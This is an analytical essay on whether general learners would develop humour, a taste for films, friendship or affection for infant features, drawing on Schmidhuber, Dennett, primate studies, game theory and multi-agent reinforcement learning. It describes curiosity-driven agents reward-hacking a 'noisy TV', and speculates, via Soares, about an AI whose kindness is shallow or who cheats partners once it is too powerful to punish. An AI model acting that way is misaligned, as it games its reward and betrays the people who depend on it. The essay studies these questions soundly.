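The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber thinks that a single reward explains both humour and a taste for films. *Driven by Compression Progress* (Schmidhuber, 2008) describes an observer that stores everything it experiences and keeps trying to shorten the record. Any regularity in the record helps to shorten it. For example, someone who knows the law of gravity can replace a long list of a falling apple's positions with the law, the starting height and a few corrections.

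Let $L_t(D)$ be the number of bits the observer needs at time $t$ to store some data $D$. Schmidhuber calls the data beautiful, for that observer, when this number is low, and interesting while the number is falling. The reward for a step of learning is the number of bits it saves on the same data:

$$I_t(D) = L_{t-1}(D) - L_t(D)$$

An observer in a dark room soon gets no reward, because its record is already as short as it can be. A screen of white noise gives no reward either, because no amount of learning will shorten the record. The observer finds both boring, and is rewarded instead by patterns that it doesn't know yet but can learn.

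Schmidhuber (2010), in *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)*, applies this to a joke. In the joke, living things are driven by the "Four Big F's": feeding, fighting, fleeing and mating. The reader expects the fourth word to begin with F. In an efficient code, a word with probability $p$ takes $-\log_2 p$ bits to store, so less likely words take more bits. Suppose, for illustration, that the reader had given "mating" a probability of 1 in 1,024. The word then takes 10 bits. The reader then sees that the writer has replaced a rude word that does begin with F with a polite one. Given that explanation, "mating" might have had a probability of one half, which would take 1 bit.

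The reader has saved 9 bits, minus the bits needed to store the explanation. The explanation takes few bits because the reader already knew the rude word and that people tend to avoid it. If the list had ended with "Tuesday", the last word would have been just as surprising, but no further thought would have let the reader store it in fewer bits.

Schmidhuber says much the same is true of films, though he doesn't work through an example. A detective film fits well. The viewer has to remember a stopped clock, a missing glove and an odd remark as separate facts until late in the film, when the murderer's plan explains all of them.

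As a theory of humour, this covers too much. Finding the rule behind a long list of numbers can save far more than 9 bits, and people who find it are pleased but don't usually laugh. Schmidhuber seems happy with the breadth. He recalls an "idiotic grin" whenever he got better at juggling three balls, and the same grin on his small daughter when she first stood up. But grinning at an achievement isn't obviously the same as finding something funny.

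He also suggested testing whether people enjoy a task most while their predictions are improving fastest. In 2021 Alexandr Ten and colleagues reported a similar experiment, in which several hundred people chose freely among four guessing games, one of them random and therefore impossible to learn. The models that best fitted their choices included both how fast people were improving and how often they were right. This is decent evidence that progress attracts people, but it doesn't show whether progress makes jokes funny.

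### Would a capable mind need it?

Schmidhuber argues that building curiosity into a machine saves a great deal of effort, because real learners have limited computing power and may go a long time between rewards. A perfect learner with unlimited time would find out for itself when learning is useful. The simulated animals of Singh and colleagues, for example, did best with a reward signal that included a taste for play. Schmidhuber assumes that understanding the past better can only help, and sets aside the possibility that curiosity can be harmful.

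He also accepts that humans evolved to have this reward. So even on his theory, a collection of task-general modules doesn't find anything funny until selection or a designer adds the reward.

One reader of Muehlhauser and Goertzel's dialogue objected that the reward ignores what the information is for. A person may make rapid progress through a long Harry Potter fan fiction when they ought to be studying biology, where progress is slow. Suppose an hour with the story saves 50 bits that are useless for anything else the person wants, and an hour of biology saves 10 bits worth £2 each. Someone who pursues compression progress will read the story, though they would be £20 better off if they estimated the value of the information and studied biology instead.

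The reader suspected that modern fiction exploits this weakness. People feel that they are making sense of their surroundings when they are making sense of a small artificial world designed for the purpose. The reader thought future intelligences might keep the drive, especially if their designers put it in, but saw no reason to expect it in most possible minds.

This is a good objection to the idea that every intelligent being would end up with humour and art. It is a weaker argument that such a being would have no use for curiosity, because estimating the value of information takes effort. Mathematicians studied prime numbers for centuries with hardly any practical use in view before cryptographers needed them, and a mathematician in 1800 could not have calculated that benefit. When such estimates are poor, an agent may do better if it likes making progress, just as an animal ignorant of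 nutrition may do better if it likes sweetness.

How poor the estimates are depends on the agent and its surroundings. An agent with good estimates would still explore, but only as a means to other ends, so it would have no reason to watch a film that taught it nothing useful.

### The agents and the television

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, tried a simpler form of curiosity on 54 simulated environments, 48 of them Atari games. The agents got no reward for scoring points. Their only reward was surprise:

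$$r_t = -\log p\big(\phi(x_{t+1}) \mid x_t, a_t\big)$$

Here $x_t$ is what the agent sees, $a_t$ is its action, and $\phi$ turns the next image into a shorter summary. The agent predicts that summary, and its reward grows with the prediction error. Schmidhuber had used prediction error in the same way in 1990, optimistically assuming that a learner's predictions will improve wherever they are bad.

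With one kind of summary, the curious agents scored more than a random agent in 75 per cent of the Atari games. In *Breakout*, the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks, and the pattern of remaining bricks gets more complicated. Losing brings back the familiar full wall, so a curious agent tries not to lose. When curious agents controlled both sides of *Pong*, they learned to keep the ball in play for so long that the game software broke down. Burda and colleagues suggest that designers make games that keep offering players something new, so seeking novelty often leads to a high score. In a few games, however, the curious agents did worse than random ones.

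The researchers also built a maze of nine rooms with a reward for reaching the last one. Agents trained on this reward alone never found it, while agents with an added curiosity reward usually learned to reach it every time. The researchers then added a television and gave the agents an action that changed the channel at random. With eight equally likely channels, each press carries $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits of surprise, even for a perfect predictor, whereas an empty corridor stops being surprising almost at once. With the television in the maze, the agents learned far more slowly, although some eventually reached the goal consistently in long enough runs.

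So a general drive led to a taste for television that was useless for the task. Researchers already knew the "noisy-TV problem" as a thought experiment, though, and Burda and colleagues built the maze to demonstrate it because they had not seen the effect in ordinary games. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) treats the watching as reward hacking. The designers used prediction error as a sign that there was something to learn, but the television produces prediction error even though the agent learns nothing from it.

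Rewarding progress instead of error should solve this, since watching random channels doesn't improve predictions. According to *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), this was the first solution anyone proposed, in 1991. Others have tried making agents attend mainly to what their own actions affect. This helps with ordinary noise, but not when agents have a remote control, which lets their actions change the noise. Counting how often an agent has visited each place works in small grid worlds but is impractical where almost every view is unique. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) returns to rewarding progress, with a method inspired partly by neuroscience, but still describes robust exploration near noisy televisions as an open problem.

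*BAMDP Shaping* also considers a curious agent that would ignore a television flipping between a few preset pictures but could watch forever if the television kept showing new ones. The televisions people have at home are much closer to the second kind. White noise bores viewers within seconds, but scriptwriters keep supplying patterns that viewers don't know yet but can follow.

An agent with Schmidhuber's reward might therefore watch films too, if it couldn't learn more from anything else nearby. But it is hard to see why it would prefer films to an unfamiliar branch of algebra. Popular films are nearly all about people, or about animals and robots that behave like people, and a reward for compression doesn't favour people over any other source of learnable patterns.

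### Mirth as a reward for catching mistakes

Matthew Hurley, the philosopher Daniel Dennett and the psychologist Reginald Adams presented a theory specifically about humour in their 2011 book *Inside Jokes*. They think that mirth, the feeling of finding something funny, is a reward for discovering that one has been taking something false for granted. The theory began as Hurley's undergraduate thesis at Tufts University, which Dennett and Adams supervised.

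*The Hurley Model of Humor*, a university course page, lists the five conditions in Dennett's version. A belief must be active in the person's mind, it must have got there without their noticing, and they must have been treating it as true. They must then find out that it is false, and the discovery must not be too upsetting.

A joke in Tufts Now's *Everyone's a Comedian* (2012) shows how this works. An elderly man is driving on the motorway when his wife rings to warn him about a madman going the wrong way on Route 280. "Not just one," he says, "there are hundreds!" The listener has assumed, probably without thinking about it, that the husband is a sensible driver in danger from somebody else. The husband's reply shows that he is the madman. If the driver had been the listener's own father, the last condition would fail and the story wouldn't be funny.

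People also laugh at other people's mistakes, because they can follow the reasoning behind them. In an example from LibreTexts' *I Laugh Because Its Absurd*, a man who has ordered a whole pizza asks for it to be cut into four slices instead of eight because he is on a diet. Fewer slices usually mean fewer calories, and the listener has to notice why that rule fails here.

Hurley, Dennett and Adams start from the fact that a mind often has to act on incomplete information. It fills the gaps with quick guesses, most of which are good enough. If it doesn't check the bad ones, they settle into memory as facts and spoil later reasoning. But checking takes time and attention that the mind could use for something else, so selection made checking enjoyable. The Huffington Post's *Time to Put Humor Under the Microscope* quotes Dennett's description of the work as "a grubby clerical job". Any mind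 that has to guess under time pressure will make hidden mistakes, so the theory suggests that a sufficiently capable robot might also need something like a sense of humour.

The argument shows that such a mind needs to correct its mistakes, but not that it needs to enjoy correcting them. Memory chips in many servers routinely detect and repair their own errors. A reward is necessary only if checking has to compete with other activities for the mind's attention, and even then it might not have to be a separate reward. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that a language model learned to go back over its own reasoning when its only rewards were for correct answers and the right format. The model had already read a great deal of text in which people correct themselves, but the result still suggests that a reward for getting things right can be enough to teach a mind to look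 for its mistakes.

The theory explains what people find funny better than compression progress does. It explains why someone may laugh when they find the glasses they were looking for on their own head, even though they learn hardly any new pattern. It also doesn't predict that most mathematics is funny. But people often correct hidden assumptions without laughing, for example when they learn that a shop closes at five instead of six. In a blog review with the same title as the book, *Inside Jokes*, Peter (2012) calls the theory the best explanation of humour the reviewer had seen, but finds some of its conditions rather arbitrary.

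Hurley told Tufts Now that brain studies were finding activity in reward systems when people are amused. We would expect this activity whatever the reason people enjoy jokes. Greengross and Mankoff (2012) point out at the start of *Inside “Inside Jokes”*, their review of the book, that there isn't even an agreed definition of humour for a theory to match.

Dennett compares jokes to chocolate cake. Comedians have learned to produce stronger mirth than everyday mistakes do, just as bakers have learned to make food sweeter than fruit. Tinbergen found the same effect in herring gull chicks, which beg for food by pecking at a red spot on a parent's beak. They pecked more at a painted knitting needle than at an accurate model of a gull's head. If Dennett is right, selection produced the pleasure of catching a mistake, and people then invented comedy because they liked that pleasure.

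### Laughter among social animals

These theories are about what happens inside one person's head, but laughter is mostly a social activity. The psychologist Robert Provine and his students recorded 1,200 episodes of laughter in public places, and fewer than a fifth followed anything like a joke. More often, somebody had said something like "I'll see you later", which contains no hidden mistake and hardly any new pattern. Students who kept diaries for Provine laughed about thirty times as often in company as alone, leaving aside television and books, though some of that gap must arise because funny things happen more often in company.

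Other animals make laugh-like sounds when they play. In 2009 Marina Davila Ross and colleagues published recordings of about twenty young apes and three human babies being tickled. They built a family tree from the acoustic features of the sounds, and it matched the one geneticists had drawn from DNA. This is good evidence that human laughter descends from a sound made by the common ancestor of the great apes. A 2021 review by Sasha Winkler and Gregory Bryant found reports of vocal play signals in 65 species.

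Rats chirp when they play or when an experimenter tickles them, and they return to be tickled again. The chirps are at around 50 kilohertz, too high for people to hear. Shimpei Ishiyama and Michael Brecht reported in 2016 that tickled rats chirped much less on a raised platform under bright light, which frightens rats. Rats also chirp when they expect food, so the sound may express pleasant excitement in general. The case for a shared origin with human laughter is therefore much weaker for rats than for apes.

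A play signal is useful because play-fighting looks a lot like fighting, and an animal that can't tell the difference may flee or bite in earnest. Matthew Gervais and David Sloan Wilson argued in 2005 that spontaneous laughter, as opposed to the polite kind, spread a playful mood through groups of early human ancestors when they were safe and well fed. They think this laughter began as a response to harmless surprises in company, such as somebody stumbling, and that people later used language to create such surprises.

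Byrnes offered a more mechanical version in 2023. He divides the brain into learning and steering systems, and puts laughter circuits in the steering system. He proposes that the hypothalamus and brainstem trigger laughter when they receive some evidence of danger, stronger evidence of safety, and evidence of being in company. Tickling fits well, since the person reaching for the child's neck and belly is someone the child trusts. A joke can supply the danger through the listener's thoughts. The madman on Route 280 would be terrifying in real life, but the listener is sitting comfortably with a friend. The benign violation theory, which The Huffington Post mentions as a rival to Hurley's, similarly holds that people are amused when something seems threatening or wrong but also all right.

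Byrnes's account explains why a baby laughs at its tenth game of peekaboo in a row, when there is little left to learn and no mistake to correct. Some wordplay is harder to explain this way, such as "Time flies like an arrow; fruit flies like a banana", which doesn't threaten anybody. If the jolt of misreading that sentence counted as a tiny alarm, almost any surprise would count, and the theory would lose much of its content.

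If laughter started as a play signal, a general learner has no particular reason to develop it. Creatures that don't play-fight, or that can inspect each other's intentions directly, wouldn't need to signal that an attack is only a game. They might still correct their mistakes, and even enjoy it, without anything a human would recognise as a sense of humour. Tufts Now reports the view that chimpanzees and bonobos like fun but don't have humour, and Peter's review notes that laughter apparently began separately from humour, as a signal of a false alarm. Human comedy could well combine an old social signal with a newer pleasure in catching mistakes.

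Geoffrey Miller, the critic of shard theory, thinks courtship also contributed. In *The Mating Mind* (2000) he argued that humour, like a peacock's tail, advertises qualities that are hard to fake, in this case a quick and healthy brain. If he is right, funny people should tend to be intelligent and do well at attracting partners. But we would expect the link with intelligence under most other theories too, and people may like a funny partner simply because they enjoy laughing. According to Peter's review, *Inside Jokes* allows that people use humour to show off their wit, but treats this as a later use of a pleasure that had already evolved for catching mistakes.

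Courtship also doesn't explain why people joke with their grandparents. *why we laugh* (2011), in *Inside Jokes*, gives a broader account in which laughter publicly shows that a person is good at catching mistakes, and so attracts friends as well as sexual partners. On any of these accounts, humour is valuable partly because other people learn something about a person from it, and a solitary learner would not get that benefit.

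### What films are for

Films are only about 130 years old, so selection can't have built a taste for them in particular. It could have built a taste for stories in general, or for the many separate things that stories contain.

The psychologist Keith Oatley compares fiction to a flight simulator, because a viewer can learn how a betrayal or a shipwreck tends to go without living through one. If this is right, reading or watching fiction should improve people's understanding of others. Comparing people who read a lot with people who don't would not settle this, because those who already understand others well may get more out of stories and so read more. Fiction can also mislead, since storytellers often choose events because they are dramatic, not because they are likely.

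Steven Pinker, by contrast, compared the arts to cheesecake in *How the Mind Works* (1997). Cheesecake appeals to older tastes for things like sugar and fat, and films could similarly offer beautiful faces, wide landscapes, gossip and danger in a concentrated form. Our enjoyment of films could then be a by-product of other tastes. Pinker thought stories could also teach their audience something, and compared them to the records of famous games that chess players study, which can prepare a player for a position they haven't yet met.

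Storytellers have their own reasons for wanting to hold attention. Peter's review describes professional comedians as exploiting mirth, and filmmakers can exploit curiosity and fear in much the same way. Storytellers compete for audiences and copy what works, so stories come to fit existing human tastes more and more closely, even if they don't benefit their audiences. This seems the best account of films, which studios test on preview audiences and re-edit before release.

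The generation claim is more plausible for films than for laughter. People don't seem to need a special desire for films, and a curious mind surrounded by skilled filmmakers could acquire the taste. But to enjoy human films, the mind would also have to care about love affairs, revenge and who is gaining or losing status in the group, and a reward for learning doesn't supply those interests. Filmmakers serving intelligent creatures with other interests would make something different.

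### Detecting a joke, enjoying it and valuing humour

Much of the generation claim's appeal comes from failing to distinguish between detecting that something is a joke, finding the joke rewarding, and wanting there to be humour in the world.

General learning can produce the ability to detect jokes. Any system that predicts what people will say has to recognise when they are joking. In 2022 Google's language model PaLM could explain some newly written jokes, and it had learned to do so by predicting text, without any reward for being amused. Detecting jokes doesn't require enjoying them, since a government censor may be excellent at spotting jokes about the president and dislike them all.

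A person can also detect the humour in a joke without enjoying it. Tufts Now describes people who study humour as going "joke blind", like someone who has eaten so many sweets that sweets no longer taste sweet. They still see exactly why a joke works. A comedian on the fortieth night of a tour is probably in the same position.

That comedian may still think that a world without jokes would be much worse. People can want others to laugh at things they will never hear themselves. A dying woman, for example, may hope that her grandchildren will tell funny stories at her funeral. A lifetime of enjoying jokes presumably helped give her this wish, much as, in shard theory, tasting juice leads a child to want juice. But enjoying jokes doesn't guarantee such a wish, because an agent could come to care only about its own amusement and not mind if everyone else stayed solemn.

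Schmidhuber's reward would make that outcome quite likely, because it depends only on the agent's record of its own experience. A joke that helps a stranger compress their experience doesn't shorten that record. To want the stranger to laugh, the agent would have to care about the stranger, or about laughter wherever it happens. Becoming better at compression wouldn't make it care about either.

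## Could general learning produce friendship and affection for kittens?

Living among others might make an agent care about them, though a reward for learning wouldn't. An agent that depends on its neighbours has good reason to find out what they want, keep its promises and return favours, and this behaviour looks a lot like friendship from the outside.

### Cooperating and caring

A shopkeeper may give honest change because cheats lose customers. He values his customers' goodwill as a means to profit, and would stop trying to earn it if he were about to close the shop. A friend wants the other person to do well even when he will get nothing in return. These motives are hard to tell apart when helping also benefits the helper, so a test has to use a case where it doesn't.

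In 1981 the psychologist Daniel Batson and his colleagues arranged such a case. Forty-four women watched a student called Elaine apparently receive painful electric shocks, and each was offered the chance to take her place. Among the women who could leave if they refused, 10 of the 11 who believed Elaine had interests and values like their own volunteered, but only 2 of the 11 who believed she was quite different did. Among those who had to keep watching if they refused, 7 of the 11 who believed she was different volunteered, probably to spare themselves the sight.

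The result is decent evidence that people sometimes help for the other person's sake, because Elaine was a stranger who could do nothing for the volunteers in return. But the groups were tiny, and someone who walked out might have expected to feel guilty later.

### When cooperation pays

In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, two hunters agree to share their catch, and each can keep the bargain or cheat. If both keep it, they get 3 points each. If both cheat, they get 1 each. If only one cheats, the cheat gets 5 and the other gets 0. Cheating always earns a hunter more, 5 instead of 3 if the partner keeps the bargain and 1 instead of 0 if the partner cheats. Two hunters who want only points and meet only once will therefore both cheat.

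Repetition can change the answer. Let $w$ be the chance, after each round, that the hunters will meet again. Suppose one of them plays "tit for tat", which means keeping the bargain in the first round and then copying the partner's last move. A partner who always keeps the bargain expects 3 points a round, or $3/(1-w)$ in total. A partner who always cheats gets 5 once and 1 in every later round. Keeping the bargain is at least as good if

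$$\frac{3}{1-w} \ge 5 + \frac{w}{1-w}, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad w \ge \tfrac{1}{2}$$

But there is a cleverer way to cheat. The partner can cheat, accept the punishment while keeping the bargain, and then cheat again, for payoffs of 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on. That comes to $5/(1-w^2)$. Keeping the bargain is at least as good as this only if

$$3(1+w) \ge 5, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad w \ge \tfrac{2}{3}$$

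So against tit for tat, cooperation holds if the chance of another round is at least two thirds, which means an average of at least three rounds. If a hunter never forgives, a chance of one half is enough, because a partner who cheats cannot make amends, but then a single misunderstanding ends the partnership.

Even a high $w$ doesn't guarantee cooperation. The best reply to somebody who always cheats is to cheat, so two cheats can be stuck at 1 point each. If both hunters know which round is the last, neither has a reason to cooperate in it, which removes the reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the start.

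The hunters don't need to like each other for any of this. An agent that wanted only images of Mickey Mouse could follow the same reasoning and be a reliable partner for as long as the partnership was useful to it.

### Why selection might add care

In 1971 the biologist Robert Trivers gave the standard account of how selection could favour helping people who are not relatives. He imagined a drowning man who has a one in two chance of dying without help. A rescuer runs a one in twenty risk of drowning, in which case both die. If their positions are later reversed and the rescued man returns the favour, each has exchanged a one in two chance of death for about one in ten. But a man who has already been saved does better by not attempting the second rescue.

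Trivers thought that selection had dealt with this through emotions. People like those who help them, feel grateful in proportion to how much the helper gave up, get angry at cheats, and feel guilty when they cheat. On his account, liking a friend is the immediate reward for helping.

In the prisoner's dilemma, liking a partner can make cooperation easier to sustain. Suppose each hunter values a point for the partner at half a point of their own. Keeping the bargain is now worth 4.5 to each of them, cheating a loyal partner is still worth 5, mutual cheating is worth 1.5, and being cheated is worth 2.5. By the same calculation as before, cooperation now needs only a one-in-four chance of another round. If the actual chance is 0.4, two hunters who care about each other can keep earning 3 points a round, while two who don't will fall to 1. Selection depends only on the points, so it can favour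 the pair who care.

However, a hunter with these values would rather keep the bargain even with a known cheat, since 2.5 is more than 1.5. The cheat would then get 5 points a round and the hunter would get none. Care of this kind can spread only if people direct it mostly at those who return it. The economist Robert Frank argued in 1988 that feelings such as affection and guilt show in the face and voice and are hard to fake, which lets people who have them find one another. A calculating partner could then do worse than a loving one, because nobody would trust the calculating one.

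Tooby and Cosmides raised a different problem in 1996, the banker's paradox. Bankers prefer to lend to people who don't need the money, because those in trouble may never repay. A forager with a broken leg needs help more than anyone but is the least likely to return it. The injury lowers the chance of another round, perhaps to below two thirds, so a partner who helps only to get help in return will leave when the forager needs them most.

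Tooby and Cosmides think people are more likely to get help in a crisis if they are hard to replace. Suppose you are ill, and your company, your skill at tracking or your knowledge of a neighbouring language is worth 10 points to me over the coming years. Nursing you would use up 3 points and raise your chance of recovery from 40 to 80 per cent. I would gain 4 points on average, which is more than the 3 I lose, so nursing you benefits me even if you never return the help. If somebody else could supply 8 of those 10 points, I would gain only 0.8 and would do better not to nurse you. Tooby and Cosmides think selection therefore made people want friends who value them for qualities that others lack, and watch for signs of who would stay with them through trouble.

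A helper who can't estimate any of these numbers may do better by simply being attached to the friend, just as an animal that knows nothing about nutrition does better by liking sweetness. The attachment would be a final value even though selection favoured it for its returns.

This account explains why people dislike keeping track of favors with friends, since prompt repayment is what they expect from a customer. In an experiment that Margaret Clark and Judson Mills published in 1979, male students helped a woman with a task, and she promptly repaid some of them. Repayment made them like her more if she was married, and presumably not looking for new company, but less if she was single and new to the university.

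Peter DeScioli and Robert Kurzban proposed in 2009 that friendship evolved mainly to secure supporters in disputes. A supporter is much less useful if they are closer to the other side, so people should prefer friends who rank them highly. In three studies, DeScioli and Kurzban asked people to rank their ten closest friends. People tended to rank a friend higher when they thought they ranked higher among that friend's other friends, even after controlling for similarity, familiarity and the benefits each friend provided. The same pattern appeared in a later study of more than ten million users of the social network MySpace, who could publish a list of their top friends.

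That fits the alliance hypothesis, but people may just assume that those they like most like them equally, and a MySpace user whom a friend ranked first might rank that friend highly in return out of politeness. The hypothesis also does not settle whether allies care about one another. An ally who would change sides for a better offer is of little use, so selection for good allies could produce real loyalty too.

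### Baboons and their companions

If friendship helped human ancestors to reproduce, lasting bonds might also help other primates to reproduce. The best-known evidence comes from *Social bonds of female baboons enhance infant survival* (Silk et al., 2003), which used 16 years of observations of wild baboons in Kenya's Amboseli basin. Silk and colleagues found that the infants of more sociable mothers were more likely to survive, whatever the mother's rank or group.

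That finding has not held up well. Creighton, Lerch and colleagues (2025), including Silk herself, argued in *Reevaluating the relationship between female sociality and infant survival in wild baboons* that infant survival could affect the mother's sociability, rather than the reverse. Adult females are attracted to young infants and groom their mothers. A mother whose infant lives attracts this company for longer, so she looks more sociable even if her companions did nothing for the infant.

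Creighton and colleagues tested this by changing the period over which they measured grooming with other females. When they used the six months after birth, a mother one unit higher on their scale had 19 per cent lower odds of losing her infant in its first year. When they used the six months before the infant's death or first birthday, the same difference was associated with 45 per cent higher odds. A real benefit shouldn't become a harm when the measurement period changes. The researchers also assigned mothers random social scores that changed only with their reproductive state and whether their infant was alive. These scores produced associations like those in the real data.

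They then repeated the original analysis with 295 females instead of 108. The estimated effect fell from 0.321 to 0.095. When they left out every period in which a mother had an infant under a year old, it fell to 0.031, which they could not distinguish from zero.

The link between bonds and a baboon's own survival is much stronger. In *Social bonds, social status and survival in wild baboons*, Campos, Villavicencio and colleagues (2020) studied 265 adult females and 277 adult males in the same population over 35 years. Females had a 37 per cent lower risk of dying at any given age if their bonds with other females were one standard deviation stronger, and a 31 per cent lower risk if their bonds with males were. Males with stronger bonds to females had a 28 per cent lower risk. High rank made no detectable difference to females' survival and may have shortened males' lives.

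A longer adult life means more chances to breed. In a mathematical model of the population, Creighton and colleagues found that sociability affected a female's reproductive success almost entirely through her own survival. So selection could favour strong bonds even if they did not benefit infants.

Even this link might not be causal, because healthier baboons may both live longer and have more energy for grooming. Studies of other primates provide some support. According to *Social ties drive post-fission group choice in blue monkeys*, female blue monkeys with strong and steady partners live longer, while those whose closest partners change from year to year are at greater risk than females with only weak ties. SciTechDaily reported that chimpanzee mothers at Gombe in Tanzania were more likely to raise surviving infants if they had been better connected socially before the birth. Measuring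 connections before the birth avoids counting company that the newborn attracted.

The claim about friendship's origin looks fairly good, though more because bonds may keep adults alive than because they protect infants. But we can't tell from grooming records whether a baboon is fond of its partner or just likes the grooming.

### Learners with no social drives

Reinforcement learning lets researchers start with agents that have no social feelings. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017), Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues put such agents into two simple games and rewarded each one only for its own success. They called the games sequential social dilemmas because cooperating required a series of actions rather than a single choice.

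In *Gathering*, two agents collected apples and could fire a beam that put the other out of play for a while. Firing earned no reward directly. The agents mostly left each other alone when apples were plentiful, but became aggressive when apples were scarce. In *Wolfpack*, two agents chased a prey, and both got a reward if they were close by when one of them caught it. The bigger the reward for a joint capture, the more they learned to hunt together.

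Agents with larger neural networks, which can learn more complicated behaviour, became more aggressive in *Gathering* and more cooperative in *Wolfpack*, because their greater ability made them better at whatever earned reward in each game.

Ordinary learners often fail to cooperate even when cooperation would benefit them all. Badjatiya, Sarkar and colleagues (2020), in *Inducing Cooperative behaviour in Sequential-Social dilemmas through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, write that agents trained on their own rewards settle into selfish behaviour that harms everyone. They got cooperation by adding a term to the training that encouraged each agent to stick to its current behaviour. In 2018, Jakob Foerster and colleagues had reported another solution, in which each agent took account of how its moves would change what the other agent learned. Two such agents learned to play something like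 tit for tat in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

By 2025 researchers were still building better tests of the same conflict. *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) introduced a set of social dilemmas that run much faster than earlier ones. The team used Schelling diagrams to check that the games are dilemmas. These diagrams show how an agent's earnings from cooperating and from defecting change with the number of others who cooperate. In a dilemma, each agent is tempted to defect, although all of them would earn more if all cooperated. An older set, *Melting Pot*, tests whether trained agents can get along with partners they have never met. Researchers evidently still have to measure cooperation among self-interested learners, and often have to engineer it.

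The agents in these experiments sometimes cooperate, but that doesn't show that they care about each other. One could test for care by taking two agents that had learned to hunt together in *Wolfpack* and changing the rules so that only the agent that made the capture scored. At first, the agents might keep waiting for each other out of habit. Further training under the new rules would probably remove the habit. If it did, that would show that they had hunted together for the points rather than because they cared about each other.

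Under shard theory, cooperation could turn into care if rewards for helping a partner strengthened a desire for the partner's success that outlasted the rewards. The agents in *Gathering* and *Wolfpack* are a poor test of this idea because they learned what to do in each situation without making plans that such a desire could influence.

In 2018 Edward Hughes, Leibo and others built something like care into agents' rewards. They penalized agents for earning more or less than the rest of the group, and compared these penalties to guilt and envy. Groups with such agents did better at tasks like keeping a shared river clean. An agent penalized for earning more than its partner is closer to a friend than one that only plays tit for tat, but the researchers built in that penalty, so the agent did not learn it from the task.

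### Would niceness arise again?

Some AI researchers have hoped that kindness would arise during training anyway, particularly if many agents had to deal with one another or if people rewarded them for being friendly. A young mind may have few ways to succeed among others, and caring about them could be one of the most common. These researchers can point out that sociopaths have not taken over the human population, presumably because people are good at spotting those who only pretend to care.

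Soares (2022) argued against this hope in *Niceness is unnatural*. He pointed out that kindness probably helped our ancestors form alliances, but that caring is only one way to do this. An agent can also earn trust by building a long record of honesty, making its thoughts easy for others to read, or merging completely with its allies. Tit for tat is a simple strategy that gets the benefits of cooperation without kindness.

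Even agents that did adopt some of their partners' goals could differ in how much weight they gave their partners, how long their patience lasted, and what they counted as cheating. In the hunting example, each hunter valued the partner's points half as much as their own, but selection could instead produce a weight of one tenth, or a weight of one half that drops to zero when the partner is old. Soares thinks that a very different mind would fill in such details very differently, and that humans might not recognise the result as niceness.

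He also doubts that such a mind would have empathy. He finds it plausible that people understand others with the same mental machinery they use to understand themselves, so that imagining a friend's pain easily becomes painful. An AI might model people in one format and itself in another, and have nothing that corresponds exactly to pain. It could then predict a person's suffering accurately without being moved by it.

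Soares's last argument is that small differences in how an AI resolves inconsistencies when it reflects on itself could greatly change how it ends up behaving. Suppose an AI's kindness is active only when a smiling person is in front of its camera. When the AI notices this inconsistency, it might extend the kindness to people it can't see, or it might discard the kindness.

Several readers agreed with much of this but objected to the conclusion. One, who had reviewed most of the posts on shard theory, argued in the comments on *Niceness is unnatural* that the accidents of human evolution matter only through the brains they produced. If engineers understood the parts of the brain that make people care, they could build something similar without repeating that history. Byrnes, who was spending most of his working time on the inborn drives behind social feelings, took a similar position. He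 thought copying those drives exactly would be a very bad plan, but hoped that people who understood them could adapt them.

The same reviewer thought that an agent which already valued altruism, and approved of valuing it, would avoid settling its inner conflicts in ways that removed its altruism. That is a good reply for an agent whose kindness is well established, but it doesn't help earlier, when kindness is only one habit among many. The reviewer accepted that getting past this earlier stage would probably be difficult.

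Someone else suggested "Niceness is contingent" as a better title, because kindness appears often and reliably in nature. Another reader complained that Soares's argument depends on a claim about alliances hedged with "presumably", and wanted experiments instead of more arguments. That complaint is fair, because nobody knows how often learning among other agents would lead to care. But none of these critics claims that care comes from general learning alone. They disagree with Soares mainly about whether people could instill it on purpose.

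There is also an explanation of human niceness that needs neither calculation nor repeated meetings. A comment on *The curious case of pretty good human inner outer alignment* credits it to the philosopher Brian Skyrms. Offspring tend to live near their parents, so individuals mostly meet others who behave as they do. Take the prisoner's dilemma again, played once, in a population of cooperators who earn 3 points each. If a rare cheat meets another cheat with probability $r$, and a cooperator otherwise, it earns on average

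$$r \times 1 + (1-r) \times 5 = 5 - 4r$$

This is less than 3 when $r$ is more than one half, so cheating dies out even though each cheat would earn less by cooperating. The commenter doubted that this would improve relations much between people and a powerful AI, which would not have evolved in the same neighbourhoods as people and would have little reason to expect them to act as it does.

### What an agent does with what is left over

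Skill at cooperation also doesn't determine what an agent does with the proceeds. Suppose two merchants each make 100 pounds a week and have to spend 60 on good wages, fair prices and occasional favours to keep their partners. They are equally pleasant to deal with. One spends the remaining 40 pounds on the partners' children, and the other spends it on Mickey Mouse figurines. Greater skill might raise the 40 pounds to 80, but the second merchant would then buy twice as many figurines.

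The merchants also behave differently when they no longer need anyone. Tit for tat deters cheating because the partner will cheat back. If one merchant becomes so powerful that retaliation can't hurt him, he can take his 5 points every round, even if the two are likely to meet again. The merchant who cares about his partner still has a reason not to cheat.

The difference may be hard to see in advance, since each merchant can be completely fair for years. Intelligence is also a poor guide to kindness. One reader of Muehlhauser and Goertzel's dialogue remarked that humans are friendlier than chimpanzees but less friendly than bonobos, and saw no relationship between computing power and niceness across the animal kingdom. Another thought the claims about bonobos were exaggerated. Even without the bonobos, a few friendly and unfriendly species could show only that intelligence and kindness don't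 always go together.

### Big eyes and round faces

Affection for kittens is harder to explain by cooperation, because a kitten can't return a favour. In 1943 Lorenz suggested that adults respond to features typical of human infants, including a large head, a high forehead, big eyes set low in the face, round cheeks, and short, plump limbs. Kittens have most of these features too.

In 2009, Melanie Glocker and her colleagues tested whether infant features make people want to care for babies. They altered photographs of real babies so that some had rounder faces, higher foreheads and bigger eyes than the originals, and others had narrower faces, lower foreheads and smaller eyes. The 122 students who rated the pictures found the babies with exaggerated infant features cuter and said they felt more inclined to look after them. In another experiment, the researchers scanned the brains of 16 women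 without children while the women looked at such pictures. The nucleus accumbens, a region involved in reward, was more active when the infant features were stronger.

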